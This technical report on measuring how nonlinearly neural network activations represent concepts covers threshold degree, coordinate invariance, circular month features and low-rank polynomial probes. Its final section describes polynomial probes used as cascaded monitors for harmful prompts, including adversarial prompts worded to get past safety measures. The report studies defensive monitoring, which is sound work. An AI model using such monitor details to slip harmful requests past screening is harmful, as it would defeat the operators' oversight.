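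Their construction uses ratios of polynomials. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "*f* and *g*" is true exactly when *f* + *g* − 1 is positive, because this sum is 1 when both are true and −1 or −3 otherwise. The sign stays the same if *f* and *g* are replaced by ratios *p*/*q* and *r*/*s* that approximate them with errors adding up to less than 1. If the denominators are positive, multiplying *p*/*q* + *r*/*s* − 1 by *qs* preserves the sign and gives the polynomial *ps* + *rq* − *qs*.

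Ratios help because they can change much more sharply than polynomials of the same degree. For instance, (1 − *MN*)/(1 + *MN*) equals 1 when *N* = 0, and a large enough *M* brings it as close as we like to −1 for every *N* ≥ 1. This ratio approximates OR with degree one, whereas a polynomial needs a degree of about √*n* to stay within 1/3 of the right value.

Sherstov (2009), in *The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree*, proved that no other construction improves on this one by more than a constant factor. (A halfspace is the set of inputs that a threshold function accepts, and the intersection of two halfspaces corresponds to the AND of their threshold functions.) The problem therefore reduces to how well a low-degree ratio of polynomials can approximate each threshold function separately. For the AND of two majorities, the degree grows like log *n*.

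The degree of the AND can grow much faster when the threshold functions have unequal weights. The same paper gives a pair whose AND has a degree of about √*n*. The weights in each function are powers of two up to about 2^√*n*, and each power appears √*n* times. Sherstov's *Optimal Bounds for Sign-Representing the Intersection of Two Halfspaces by Polynomials* (2009) then showed that the degree can grow at the maximum possible rate. If one draws the weights at random in a suitable way, the AND almost always has a degree proportional to *n*, and any polynomial for it has exponentially many monomials.

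In all three cases, the degree is about the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest absolute values of the score, which is the weighted sum minus its threshold. For a majority of *n* bits, this ratio is about *n*, and the degree is about log *n*. For the other two pairs, the ratios are about 2^√*n* and 2^*n*, and the degrees are about √*n* and *n* (up to constant factors). Sherstov's worst case therefore needs weights of exponentially different sizes, which a trained network is unlikely to have. With equal weights, the mismatch between degree and network size is mild.

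### "A and B are both strong"

Suppose a layer stores two features, A and B, along separate directions, and let *a* and *b* be their strengths, each measured from the level at which the feature counts as strong. Then "A and B are both strong" is true in the upper-right quadrant of the (*a*, *b*) plane, as with the two majorities. This is a natural concept for a network to compute, and it takes three threshold units.

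The degree depends on how many examples lie near the thresholds. Suppose *a* and *b* can each be positive or negative, with any absolute value between γ and 1. A line *a* + *b* = *c* has to put (γ, γ) on the "yes" side, so 2γ > *c*, and (1, −γ) on the "no" side, so 1 − γ < *c*. Both inequalities can hold only if γ is greater than 1/3, and tilting the line doesn't help because swapping *a* and *b* leaves the problem unchanged. So a linear probe works if both features are nearly binary, but fails if they vary continuously.

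For smaller gaps, *Intersection of Halfspaces* describes a 2004 result by Klivans and Servedio that a degree proportional to log(1/γ) is enough, so halving the gap adds only a constant to the degree. If there is no gap, no polynomial classifies every point correctly, by the same odd-and-even argument as in the proof above.

Degree alone doesn't distinguish an intricate concept from a plain conjunction of two graded features with many borderline cases. Either might produce an accuracy-by-degree curve that rises slowly from degree one to degree six.

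### Coefficients, monomials, units and layers

Degree is one of several ways to grade a yes-or-no property. Oztop and Asada (2020) define two others alongside it in *On the weight and density bounds of Polynomial threshold functions*. The density of a property is the smallest number of monomials in any polynomial whose sign gives the right answer on every input. The weight is the smallest sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in any such polynomial with integer coefficients. One can also count the units, connections and layers of a threshold circuit (a network of threshold units) that computes the property.

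These measures rank properties very differently:

| Property of *n* bits | Degree | Monomials (bits as ±1) | Threshold units | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | *n* | 1 | *n* + 1 are enough | 1 or −1 |
| Which of two *n*/2-bit numbers is larger | 1 | *n* + 1 are enough | 1 | exponentially large |
| Majority in both of two groups | about log *n* | *n*^*O*(log *n*) are enough | 3 | 1 |
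| Sherstov's random pair, joined by AND | about *n* | exponentially many | 3 | exponentially large |

Density, the number of terms in a polynomial, is an appealing measure because a polynomial with few terms is easy to read. Oztop and Asada show that no property needs more than three quarters of the 2ⁿ possible monomials. But O'Donnell and Servedio point out that density, unlike degree, depends heavily on how one writes the bits. Parity is the extreme case, and *Representing Boolean Functions Using Polynomials* (Zou, 2013) gives a milder one. For "this ten-bit number is prime", an earlier method produced a polynomial with 633 terms. Zou needed only 115 after switching to arithmetic modulo 2 and adding a separate variable for the negation of each bit.

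A property of low degree can still be impractical to learn if its weights must differ greatly in size. For example, a threshold function can compare two 20-bit numbers by giving their bits weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, positive for one number and negative for the other, so the comparison has degree one. But a difference in the top bit has to outweigh differences in all the lower bits, so the weights can't be much more even than this. Podolskii (2013), in *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions*, proves that the top weight must be at least 2^(*k* − 2) times the bottom one for *k*-bit numbers, which is 262,144 times for 20 bits. A linear probe trained on a few thousand examples, with the usual penalty on large weights, would probably misjudge which of two close numbers is larger.

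A slightly higher degree can make the large weights unnecessary, as it does for decision lists. A decision list is a series of rules such as "if this bit is on, answer yes", where the first rule that applies determines the answer. It has degree one, but each rule may need a weight larger than those of all the later rules combined. Beigel proved in 1994 that, for a particular list of *n* rules, a polynomial of degree *d* needs a weight of at least 2^(*cn*/*d*²), where *c* is a positive constant. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* constructs polynomials that nearly match this bound for every decision list, as long as *d* is at most the cube root of *n*. Tripling the degree therefore divides the exponent by about nine.

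The required weight can also rise sharply when the degree drops by one. For every *d* from 1 to *n* − 1, *A Small Decrease in the Degree of a Polynomial with a Given Sign Function* (Podolskii and Sherstov, 2010) constructs a property that has a polynomial of degree *d* + 1 with a weight of only about *n*², but needs a weight exponential in *n* at degree *d*. The paper proves a similar result for the number of monomials. Podolskii shows that some properties need a doubly exponential weight at some intermediate degrees, at least 2 to the power of about 2^(2*n*/5), although a weight of 2^*O*(*n*) is always enough at degree *n*.

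Measuring degree with a trained probe therefore gives the lowest degree at which moderate coefficients work, which may be higher than the threshold degree used in the theorems. The probe's result is arguably more useful, since coefficients that span many orders of magnitude would be fragile even if a probe could find them.

### Why not measure the size of the smallest network?

The size of the smallest network that computes a concept seems a natural measure of how hard the concept is for a network, but nobody knows how to find that size efficiently. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is to decide, given the full table of a concept's 2ⁿ answers and a number *s*, whether some circuit of at most *s* gates produces the table. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) notes that the problem is in NP, so a proposed circuit is quick to check, but nobody has shown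 that it is NP-complete. For monotone circuits, which have no negations, even approximating the minimum size is hard under a standard assumption, according to *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026).

Linear programming can find the threshold degree from the same table, in time polynomial in the table's length. For a given degree *d*, each input gives one linear inequality on the coefficients, and the program either finds coefficients that satisfy all of them or shows that none exist. O'Donnell and Servedio explain that a proof that none exist is a weighting of the inputs under which the property has zero correlation with every monomial of degree *d* or less. For XOR and degree one, equal weights on the four inputs are enough, since each bit agrees with the XOR exactly half the time.

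Theorems about degree are also more exact. O'Donnell and Servedio proved that when two properties depend on separate bits, the degree of their XOR is exactly the sum of their degrees. For example, the inner product modulo 2 is true when an odd number of the pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) have both bits on. It is the XOR of *n* separate ANDs, each of degree one, so its degree is *n*. There is no comparably simple answer for network size, which depends on the type of unit. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* reports that threshold networks need a number of units at least proportional to *n*, and constructs a sigmoid network with only about √(*n* log *n*) units, if there is no limit on the size of the weights or the precision of the outputs. For sigmoid networks with two hidden layers and moderate weights, the paper proves that one explicit function needs at least about *n*^1.5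 units, although a counting argument shows that most functions need exponentially many.

Even when a small network exists, it may also be very hard to find from examples. When an example of "both A and B" is negative, the label doesn't show which condition failed. *Intersection of Halfspaces* cites a 2008 result by Khot and Saket that it is computationally hard to find an AND of any constant number of threshold functions that does better than chance, even if every example lies some distance from both boundaries. Under the same condition, the polynomial of degree log(1/γ) is relatively easy to find. A polynomial probe can therefore detect a conjunction even when the three-unit network that computes it would be hard to find.

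Some concepts of high degree can also be learned faster than the polynomial method allows. Sherstov's lower bound means that this method takes exponential time on the worst pairs of threshold functions, and for a long time no other method did better in general. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time 2^√*n*, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. It guesses random directions until one lines up slightly with a hidden threshold function. Among the examples that lie far enough along that direction, this function nearly always has the same output. If the output is "no", almost all of these examples are negative. If it is "yes", their labels depend only on the other function, which linear programming can learn. Each such direction yields a classifier only slightly better than chance, and a standard procedure called boosting combines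 many of these classifiers into an accurate one.

Networks of increasing width form nested classes, as polynomials of increasing degree do, so one could plot accuracy against width instead. But fitting these networks is not a convex problem, so a flat stretch in the curve might only mean that training stopped at a poor local minimum. The hidden units can also be hard to interpret, whereas a large coefficient on *xy* shows that *x* and *y* interact.

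The number of units and layers required is the right measure of whether the rest of a network could compute a concept from a given layer, and a high degree is no evidence that it couldn't. Degree is the better measure of how nonlinearly the layer itself represents the concept, because one can compute it and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The size of the coefficients indicates whether a probe could realistically find the separating polynomial. Counting monomials is useful only when each coordinate has a meaning, such as the strength of a known feature, because rotating the axes can turn one product into hundreds.

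## Defining the degree of a concept in a network's activations

The threshold degree of a property of *n* bits is exact, because there are only 2ⁿ inputs to check. Activations are lists of real numbers, and a researcher sees only a sample of them. The obvious way to carry the definition over is to collect labelled activations and find the lowest degree of polynomial that is positive on every activation with the concept and negative on all the others. (Powers such as *x*₁² now count, since the square of a real number is usually a different number, so the degree can exceed the number of coordinates.)

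With too few examples, the degree comes out too low. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a linear probe can fit almost any set of 769 activations whatever their labels, so even random labels would have degree one. With many examples, the degree can come out too high, because one mislabelled text may force the polynomial to curve around a single point. Scoring the probes on held-out data shows when they have only fit random labels, and tolerating some errors keeps a few wrong labels from raising the degree.

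### A definition with a tolerance

Fix a concept, a layer and a collection of inputs. Let *a*ₖ be the held-out accuracy of the best probe of degree *k*, and let *A* be the best held-out accuracy that any probe reaches. The degree of the concept, with margin ε, is the smallest *k* for which

*a*ₖ ≥ *A* − ε

If the best probe of any kind is 94% accurate and the margin is one percentage point, the concept's degree is the lowest at which a polynomial probe reaches 93%. For rare concepts, AUC can replace accuracy.

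Only part of this definition is published. Minsky and Papert defined the exact version for bits. Lee and Kondor define a version with a tolerance, the lowest degree at which the AUC on test data is at least 0.99, but their polynomials take the scores of simpler probes as inputs. This report extends the idea to whole activations and measures the margin from the best probe's score instead of from a fixed number. Measuring from the best probe is necessary because labels contain mistakes. If 5% of a balanced set of test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe scores about 95%, so a fixed threshold of 99% would leave the concept without a degree.

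The choice of margin can change a concept's measured degree. Lee and Kondor tested the concept "this word is a noun, singular and the subject of its sentence" on Pythia-70m, the smallest of their three language models. The AUC was 0.956 at degree one, 0.976 at degree two and 0.977 at degree three. None of these reaches their threshold of 0.99, so the threshold doesn't assign the concept a degree of three or lower. If the ceiling is 0.977, the degree is two with a margin of 0.01 and one with a margin of 0.03.

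It is therefore better to report the whole accuracy-by-degree curve and use the degree to summarize it. The curve also distinguishes a concept like XOR, where accuracy rises from chance at degree one to 1.0 at degree two, from a concept where accuracy starts at 0.956 and improves slightly. Other curves are flat from degree one. For whether a word is singular or plural, a linear probe on Pythia-70m had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.919, and a probe with every product of two coordinates had 0.917, so the concept has degree one at any reasonable margin.

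The ceiling *A* is only an estimate, based on the probes tried so far. A stronger probe could raise it, and the degree might then rise too.

### Stretching, rotating and shifting the activations

The degree should not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the axes used for activation space. Suppose we replace each activation *h* with *h*′ = *Mh* + *b*, where *M* is an invertible matrix and *b* is a fixed shift. Each old coordinate is a weighted sum of the new ones plus a constant. Substituting these sums into a polynomial of degree *k* gives a polynomial in the new coordinates that has degree at most *k* and the same value on every input. The reverse substitution cannot raise the degree either, so the lowest degree that separates the concept is the same in both coordinate systems.

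For XOR with bits written as ±1, let *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*. The product *xy* becomes (*u*² − *v*²)/4, which has two terms instead of one but is still quadratic.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove a similar result for a measure of how nearly a flat boundary separates two classes. The measure is based on the fewest non-target examples that must fall on the target class's side of the boundary when every target example is on that side, and it equals 1 when there are none. A linear map followed by a shift cannot change the measure if it keeps distinct points distinct, even if it maps them into a space with more dimensions, but nonlinear activation functions can. At one setting, GELU and SiLU raised the measure from 0.6 to 0.975.

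The guarantee covers the best possible probe of each degree. A trained probe may still depend slightly on the choice of axes, for instance because training penalises large weights. Lee and Kondor tested this by applying 20 random linear transformations to 29 coordinates derived from Pythia-70m's activations and retraining the probes each time. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0008 for linear probes, 0.0040 for quadratic probes, and 0.19 for an MLP with a similar number of parameters.

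### Why the invariance singles out polynomials

Lee and Kondor justify this kind of invariance with a thought experiment about two models that produce identical output scores on every input. In a language model, a matrix *R* turns the last layer's activation *h* into one score for each word in the vocabulary. If the second model uses *R*′ and *h*′, then *R*′*h*′ = *Rh* for every input. Suppose activations have *d* entries in both models. We can invert the square matrix formed by *d* linearly independent rows of *R*′, so *h*′ equals a fixed matrix times *h*. This fixed matrix is also invertible if *R* and *R*′ have full rank and the activations do not all lie in a smaller subspace. If the scores include a constant for each word, the activations can also differ by a shift.

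If two models behave identically, a measure of how nonlinearly they represent a concept should presumably give the same result for both. The family of probes should therefore stay the same under any change of coordinates that leaves a model's behavior unchanged. Lee and Kondor's theorem, described earlier, also requires the probes' scores to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which keeps the probes from being flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

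A few examples show why only polynomials meet both conditions. A family that contains sin *x*₁ must also contain sin 2*x*₁, sin 3*x*₁ and so on, because stretching the axis produces them, and no finite-dimensional space contains them all. A family that contains *x*₁² must also contain (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² and (*x*₁ + 1)², and taking differences of such terms yields *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁ and the constants. A family with one quadratic term therefore contains every other term of degree two or less. MLPs of a fixed width keep that width under a linear change of coordinates, but their scores do not form a linear space, since the sum of two networks with 128 hidden units can need 256.

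The thought experiment applies only to the last layer. In the middle of a plain feed-forward network, the next layer's weights can still undo any invertible linear change, so ignoring such changes still makes sense. But two networks with identical outputs may have activations that differ in other ways too. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

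### Nonlinear changes of coordinates

A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter a concept's degree even when it loses no information. For example, the concept "*y* is greater than *x*²" in a plane has degree two, because its boundary is a parabola. If we replace *y* with *y*′ = *y* − *x*² and keep *x*, the concept becomes "*y*′ is positive", which has degree one. Adding *x*² to *y*′ recovers *y*, so both versions contain the same information.

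We can't fix this by treating all invertible changes as equivalent, because every concept would then have degree one. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of distinct points into any other arrangement. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports the same difficulty for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by matching the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the matching can be any nonlinear function, under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In the paper's experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

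Degree therefore measures how a concept relates to the coordinates a layer actually uses, up to linear changes.

### Degree in basic features and degree in activations

A concept can have one degree as a function of simpler features and another as a function of a layer's activations. If a layer has directions for two bits, *x* and *y*, and also gives their XOR its own direction, the activation is

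*x* *W*₁ + *y* *W*₂ + (*x* XOR *y*) *W*₃

and when the three directions are linearly independent, a weighted sum of the coordinates recovers the last term. The concept then has degree one in the activations, while its degree in the bits is still two.

If a weighted sum of coordinates recovers each basic feature exactly, a concept's degree in activations is no higher than its degree in basic features. This is because substituting those weighted sums into the polynomial in the features does not raise its degree. If the features interfere with one another too much for linear probes to recover them, the degree in activations can be higher.

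Lee and Kondor measured degree using features as the polynomial's variables. They gave sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." to Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and trained one linear probe for the truth of each letter. At six layers of each model, they fitted polynomials in the three probe scores to predict logical combinations of the letters. "A and B", "A, B and C" and "at least two of the three" all had degree one, A XOR B had degree two, and the parity of all three had degree three. For parity, the AUC was at most 0.48 at degree one and at most 0.68 at degree two, but at least 0.999 at degree three.

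The degrees were the same at every layer, and the paper concludes that degree is a property of the task, not the layer. This is true of the degree in features, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. All three probes had an AUC of 1.000, so the polynomials' inputs were effectively three noiseless bits, with no other information from the layer. A probe on the whole activation could find a lower degree at any layer where the network had already computed the XOR.

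Subject–verb agreement is a more natural test. The two words agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the opposite of an XOR. Lee and Kondor computed 30 probe scores for each word. On Pythia-410m, a linear probe on the 60 scores had an AUC of 0.755, a probe with all products of two scores had 0.872, and a probe with a single product of two weighted sums had 0.955. The probe with all products can represent any function that the single-product probe can, so its lower AUC must come from overfitting. It had 1,830 features and was fitted to 4,000 pairs of words, on which its AUC was 1.000. When the inputs were whole activations instead of scores, the best probe with products reached only 0.723. A measured curve can therefore fall well below what polynomials of a given degree could achieve.

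Whole numbers give an extreme example of how much the coordinates matter. If a layer stored the numbers from 0 to 999 at equal intervals along a line, "is even" would have degree 999, since a polynomial would have to cross zero between every pair of neighbours. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested linear probes on their vectors for these numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe for odd and even scored 96 in a transformer. In an LSTM, an older type of language model, it was at chance. (This shows that "is even" isn't linear in the LSTM, but a failed linear probe can't show whether the degree is higher or the information is missing.)

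### Twelve months on a circle

The months of the year make it possible to calculate degrees exactly. Suppose a layer places them at equal intervals around a circle, so that month *m* has the coordinates

*x* = cos θ, *y* = sin θ, with θ = 30° × *m*

On this circle, the degree of any concept is half the number of times its label changes on the way around from January back to January.

| Concept | J F M A M J J A S O N D (1 = yes) | Changes | Degree |
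|---|---|---|---|
| Winter (December to February) | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Name contains an R | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Name begins with J | 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 |
| First month of a quarter | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Has 31 days | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Even-numbered | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 12 | 6 |

To see why, write a polynomial in *x* and *y* in terms of the angle. Products of sines and cosines turn into sines and cosines of multiples of θ. For example, *x*² = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 and *xy* = (sin 2θ)/2. A polynomial of degree *k* therefore becomes a trigonometric polynomial,

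*a*₀ + *a*₁ cos θ + *b*₁ sin θ + … + *a*ₖ cos *k*θ + *b*ₖ sin *k*θ

A trigonometric polynomial of degree *k* has at most 2*k* zeros on the circle, unless it is zero everywhere. To see this, let *z* = cos θ + *i* sin θ. Each cosine or sine of *j*θ is then a combination of *z*ʲ and *z*⁻ʲ, so multiplying the trigonometric polynomial by *z*ᵏ gives an ordinary polynomial in *z* of degree at most 2*k*, which has at most 2*k* zeros. The trigonometric polynomial must cross zero wherever the label changes, so if the label changes *c* times around the circle, *k* is at least *c*/2.

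A degree of *c*/2 is also enough. The number of changes is always even, because the label returns to its starting value after a full circle. We can therefore group the points where the label changes into pairs and draw a straight line through each pair. Each line has a linear polynomial that is zero on that line and changes sign on the circle only at the line's two points. The product of these *c*/2 polynomials has degree *c*/2 and changes sign only where the label changes, so its sign gives the right labels, after multiplying by −1 if necessary. For winter, one line separates December, January and February from the rest of the year.

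Lee and Kondor placed 2*N* points around a circle, with labels that alternated between yes and no, for every *N* from two to eight. Probes of degree *N* were 98.5% to 99.5% accurate on held-out points, while probes of degree *N* − 1 were at chance.

The failure at degree *N* − 1 depends partly on how one fits the probe. For even-numbered months, a polynomial of degree *k* can label 6 + *k* of the 12 months correctly, so the best possible accuracy rises from 7 out of 12 at degree one to 11 out of 12 at degree five. The usual fitting method, minimising cross-entropy, doesn't find these polynomials. The alternating labels have zero correlation with every term below degree six, so cross-entropy is lowest when all the weights are zero. The measured accuracy therefore stays at 50% up to degree five and jumps to 100% at degree six. The best possible accuracy also reaches 100% at degree six, but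 with a margin of ten percentage points it would give degree five.

### Circular features in real networks

Concepts defined on the circle range from degree one to degree six, so the circle is neither linear nor nonlinear for a probe. Counting label changes also gives the degree of the earlier weekday example, in which no line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days. The labels change four times, so that concept has degree two.

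Engels and colleagues define when a feature needs more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least an estimated 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, so they were far from independent. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* makes the related proposal to represent a concept with many values as a subspace instead of a direction.

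In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the number of dimensions matters less than whether features add together and whether a stronger feature produces a longer vector. A circular feature can meet both conditions. He also writes that a single property chosen in advance, as in probing, still corresponds to a direction. On the circle of months, this is true of whether the month is June, a label that changes twice around the circle, but not of whether the month is even-numbered.

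The learned representations of the months combine more than one circle, so they do not lie in a single plane. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the circular arrangement to how often two months appear together in text, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that word vectors trained on such statistics contain waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on, with faster waves being weaker, and they found a similar geometry in language models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured two of these circles in word vectors derived from Wikipedia. The typical step from one month to the next was 31° on the main, once-a-year circle and 66° on the weaker, twice-a-year circle, close to the ideal values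 of 30° and 60°.

The second circle lowers the degree of some concepts because its coordinates are cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which a probe would otherwise have to compute by multiplying the first circle's coordinates. With both circles, a polynomial of degree *k* can produce waves that repeat up to 2*k* times a year. In the ideal case, "name begins with J" falls from degree two to one, "has 31 days" from five to three, and "even-numbered" from six to three. If the second circle is weak, the polynomial needs large coefficients to use it, so in noisy data the measured degree may stay higher. Anthropic warns that components outside a clean two-dimensional projection can look like noise but still be essential to the geometry. This is a reason to measure degree on the whole activation, not only on the plane where the circle looks clearest.

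The shape of a representation also doesn't determine how a model computes with it. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as which month comes a given number of months after another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. At the layer where it does the addition, the model represents the sum with waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, among others. Since 12 is even, an even sum always means an even-numbered month, so "the answer is an even-numbered month" should have degree one at that layer, compared with six on the ideal circle.

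### The degree depends on the inputs

Removing inputs can lower the exact degree but never raise it, since a polynomial that separates all the activations also separates any subset of them. If a collection of texts mentions only June, July, August and September, "has 31 days" is true only of July and August. A single line separates these two from the others, so the degree is one instead of five. Similarly, if the two bits in XOR are never on together, XOR is the same as OR, which has degree one.

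With a tolerance, the degree also depends on how often each input occurs. If both bits are on in only 1% of texts, the rule "at least one is on" agrees with XOR 99% of the time, so XOR has degree one under a tolerance of two percentage points. Unequal frequencies probably also explain why the linear probe for subject–verb agreement had an AUC of 0.755, rather than the 0.5 it would have had if all four combinations of singular and plural were equally common. If most of the agreeing pairs are singular, a score for how singular the two words are will rank most of them above the mismatched pairs. Rebalancing the four combinations would lower the curve at degree one without changing the network.

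## Polynomial probes that add one degree at a time

To draw an accuracy-by-degree curve, a researcher has to fit a probe at each degree. In principle this takes only a small change to the linear probe. A quadratic probe treats every product of two coordinates as an extra coordinate and then fits an ordinary linear probe to the longer list. For an activation with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, the score is

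score = *b* + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *w*₃*x*² + *w*₄*xy* + *w*₅*y*²

A quadratic probe is still a weighted sum with adjustable weights, so minimising cross-entropy remains a convex problem. A cubic probe adds the products of three coordinates, and so on.

The method works well on short activations. Lee and Kondor hid two bits in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the bits were equal. The linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and the quadratic probe 1.000. Real activations are much longer, so the number of products becomes a serious obstacle.

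### Counting the products

A monomial of degree at most *k* is a choice of *k* factors, with repeats allowed, from the *D* coordinates and the number 1, which fills any unused places. (For *k* = 3, *x*² is *x* · *x* · 1.) The number of such choices is

(*D* + *k*)! / (*D*! *k*!)

or "*D* + *k* choose *k*". For 64 dimensions and degree two it is 2,145. For *D* = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the counts are:

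| Degree | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 |
| 2 | 8,394,753 |
| 3 | about 11.5 billion |
| 4 | about 11.8 trillion |
| 5 | about 9.6 quadrillion |

A cubic probe would have more coefficients than the language model has parameters. A quadratic probe fits easily in memory, but it has 8 million coefficients, and few labelled datasets contain that many examples. With fewer examples than coefficients, the probe can usually fit any set of labels.

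### Fewer coordinates, or fewer free weights

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions in the activations first. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and the probe uses only the coordinates along the first few of these directions. With 50 components, a quadratic probe has 1,326 coefficients and a cubic probe has 23,426.

Since the projection is linear, a polynomial that works on the components corresponds to one of the same degree on the whole activation. The projection therefore can't make a concept's degree look too low, but it can make it look too high. For example, a layer might have strong directions for two bits and a faint one for their XOR. If the projection keeps the bits and discards the XOR direction, the XOR's measured degree is two, even though a linear probe on the whole activation would succeed.

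Lee and Kondor saw this kind of loss when they transferred linear probes between two synthetic representations that shared eight relevant dimensions. When they aligned the representations through principal components, the transferred probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.996 with no irrelevant dimensions and 0.573 with 56, because the components had captured the irrelevant variation.

The other remedy keeps every coordinate but restricts the weights. The quadratic part of a probe on an activation *z* has a weight for each pair of coordinates, and a low-rank probe replaces this large table with a sum of *R* squares:

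λ₁(*u*₁ · *z*)² + λ₂(*u*₂ · *z*)² + … + λ_R(*u*_R · *z*)²

Each *u* is a list of *D* weights and each λ is a single number. This form can express any quadratic when *R* = *D*, so it restricts the quadratic only when *R*, called the rank, is less than *D*. XOR needs only one square. With bits written as ±1, (*x* + *y*)² is 4 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ, so 2 − (*x* + *y*)² is positive exactly when XOR is true.

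Higher degrees use higher powers of *u* · *z* in place of the squares, with new weights for each degree. Each degree above the first adds *R*(*D* + 1) parameters. At rank 64 and *D* = 4,096, a degree-five probe has 1,052,929 parameters instead of 9.6 quadrillion.

A variant multiplies *k* different weighted sums together instead of raising one sum to the *k*th power, so it needs about *k* times as many parameters. The single-product probe that did best on subject–verb agreement has this form. It outscored the full quadratic in all three Pythia models Lee and Kondor tested, so restricting a probe to this form can help it as well as limit it.

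Low rank also preserves the invariance that motivated polynomials. A linear change of coordinates turns each weighted sum into another weighted sum, so the rank stays the same. Keeping only a few monomials also saves parameters, but the choice of monomials depends on the axes. Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic target in 64 dimensions and then changed the coordinates at random 20 times. They could rewrite the full quadratic probe for the new coordinates with errors of about 10⁻¹¹, but a probe restricted to the 50 monomials that had been best in the old coordinates did far worse than a constant guess.

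### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used the low-rank form to detect harmful requests to language models. They weren't trying to measure degree. A company that monitors every request wants a cheap check for most of them and a stronger one for difficult cases, and a polynomial can provide both because one can compute its terms in order and stop at any point. They call the result a truncated polynomial classifier. Up to degree *n*, its score is

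*P*ₙ(*z*) = *b* + *w* · *z* + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (*u*ₖᵣ · *z*)ᵏ

where *k* runs from 2 to *n* and *r* from 1 to *R*. Stopping at *n* = 1 gives exactly a linear probe.

Training all the terms together would not make the lower-degree versions of the probe useful, because the lower terms only have to be right in combination with the higher ones. For example, the polynomial −*N*² + 4*N* − 3.5, where *N* is the number of "on" bits, is positive only when exactly two bits are on. Without the square, 4*N* − 3.5 is positive for every input with at least one bit on.

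Oldfield and colleagues therefore train one degree at a time:

1. Fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze its weights.
2. Add the squares and adjust only their weights, so as to minimise the cross-entropy of the combined score.
3. Freeze these weights too, add the cubes, and continue in the same way up to degree five.

Each stage corrects the errors of the previous ones. In one comparison, training in stages produced good classifiers at every degree, while joint training often produced poor ones at the lower degrees.

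A monitor can also evaluate the same polynomial to a different degree for each prompt. After each degree, it converts the score so far into a probability of harm and stops if this is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it stops after the linear step if the probability is 0.97, but continues to the degree-two terms if it is 0.6. With τ = 0.5, it stops at degree one for every prompt, and with τ = 0, it continues to degree five for practically all of them. With intermediate settings, this cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

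The degree at which a prompt leaves the cascade does not indicate the degree of the concept. A prompt leaves early because it lies far from the concept's boundary, and even a concept with a complicated boundary has many prompts far from it.

### Harmful prompts in four language models

The main experiment used WildGuardMix, a collection of about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labeled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are adversarial, meaning they are worded to get past safety measures. Oldfield and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so they measured the degree of the concept in the average activation.

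They tested two layers in each of four models with up to 30 billion parameters, using degree five, rank 64 and five random seeds. The table gives results on the test prompts for the layer that did best on validation prompts held back from the training set. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags).

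| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Degree five | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |
| Gain of degree five over linear | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

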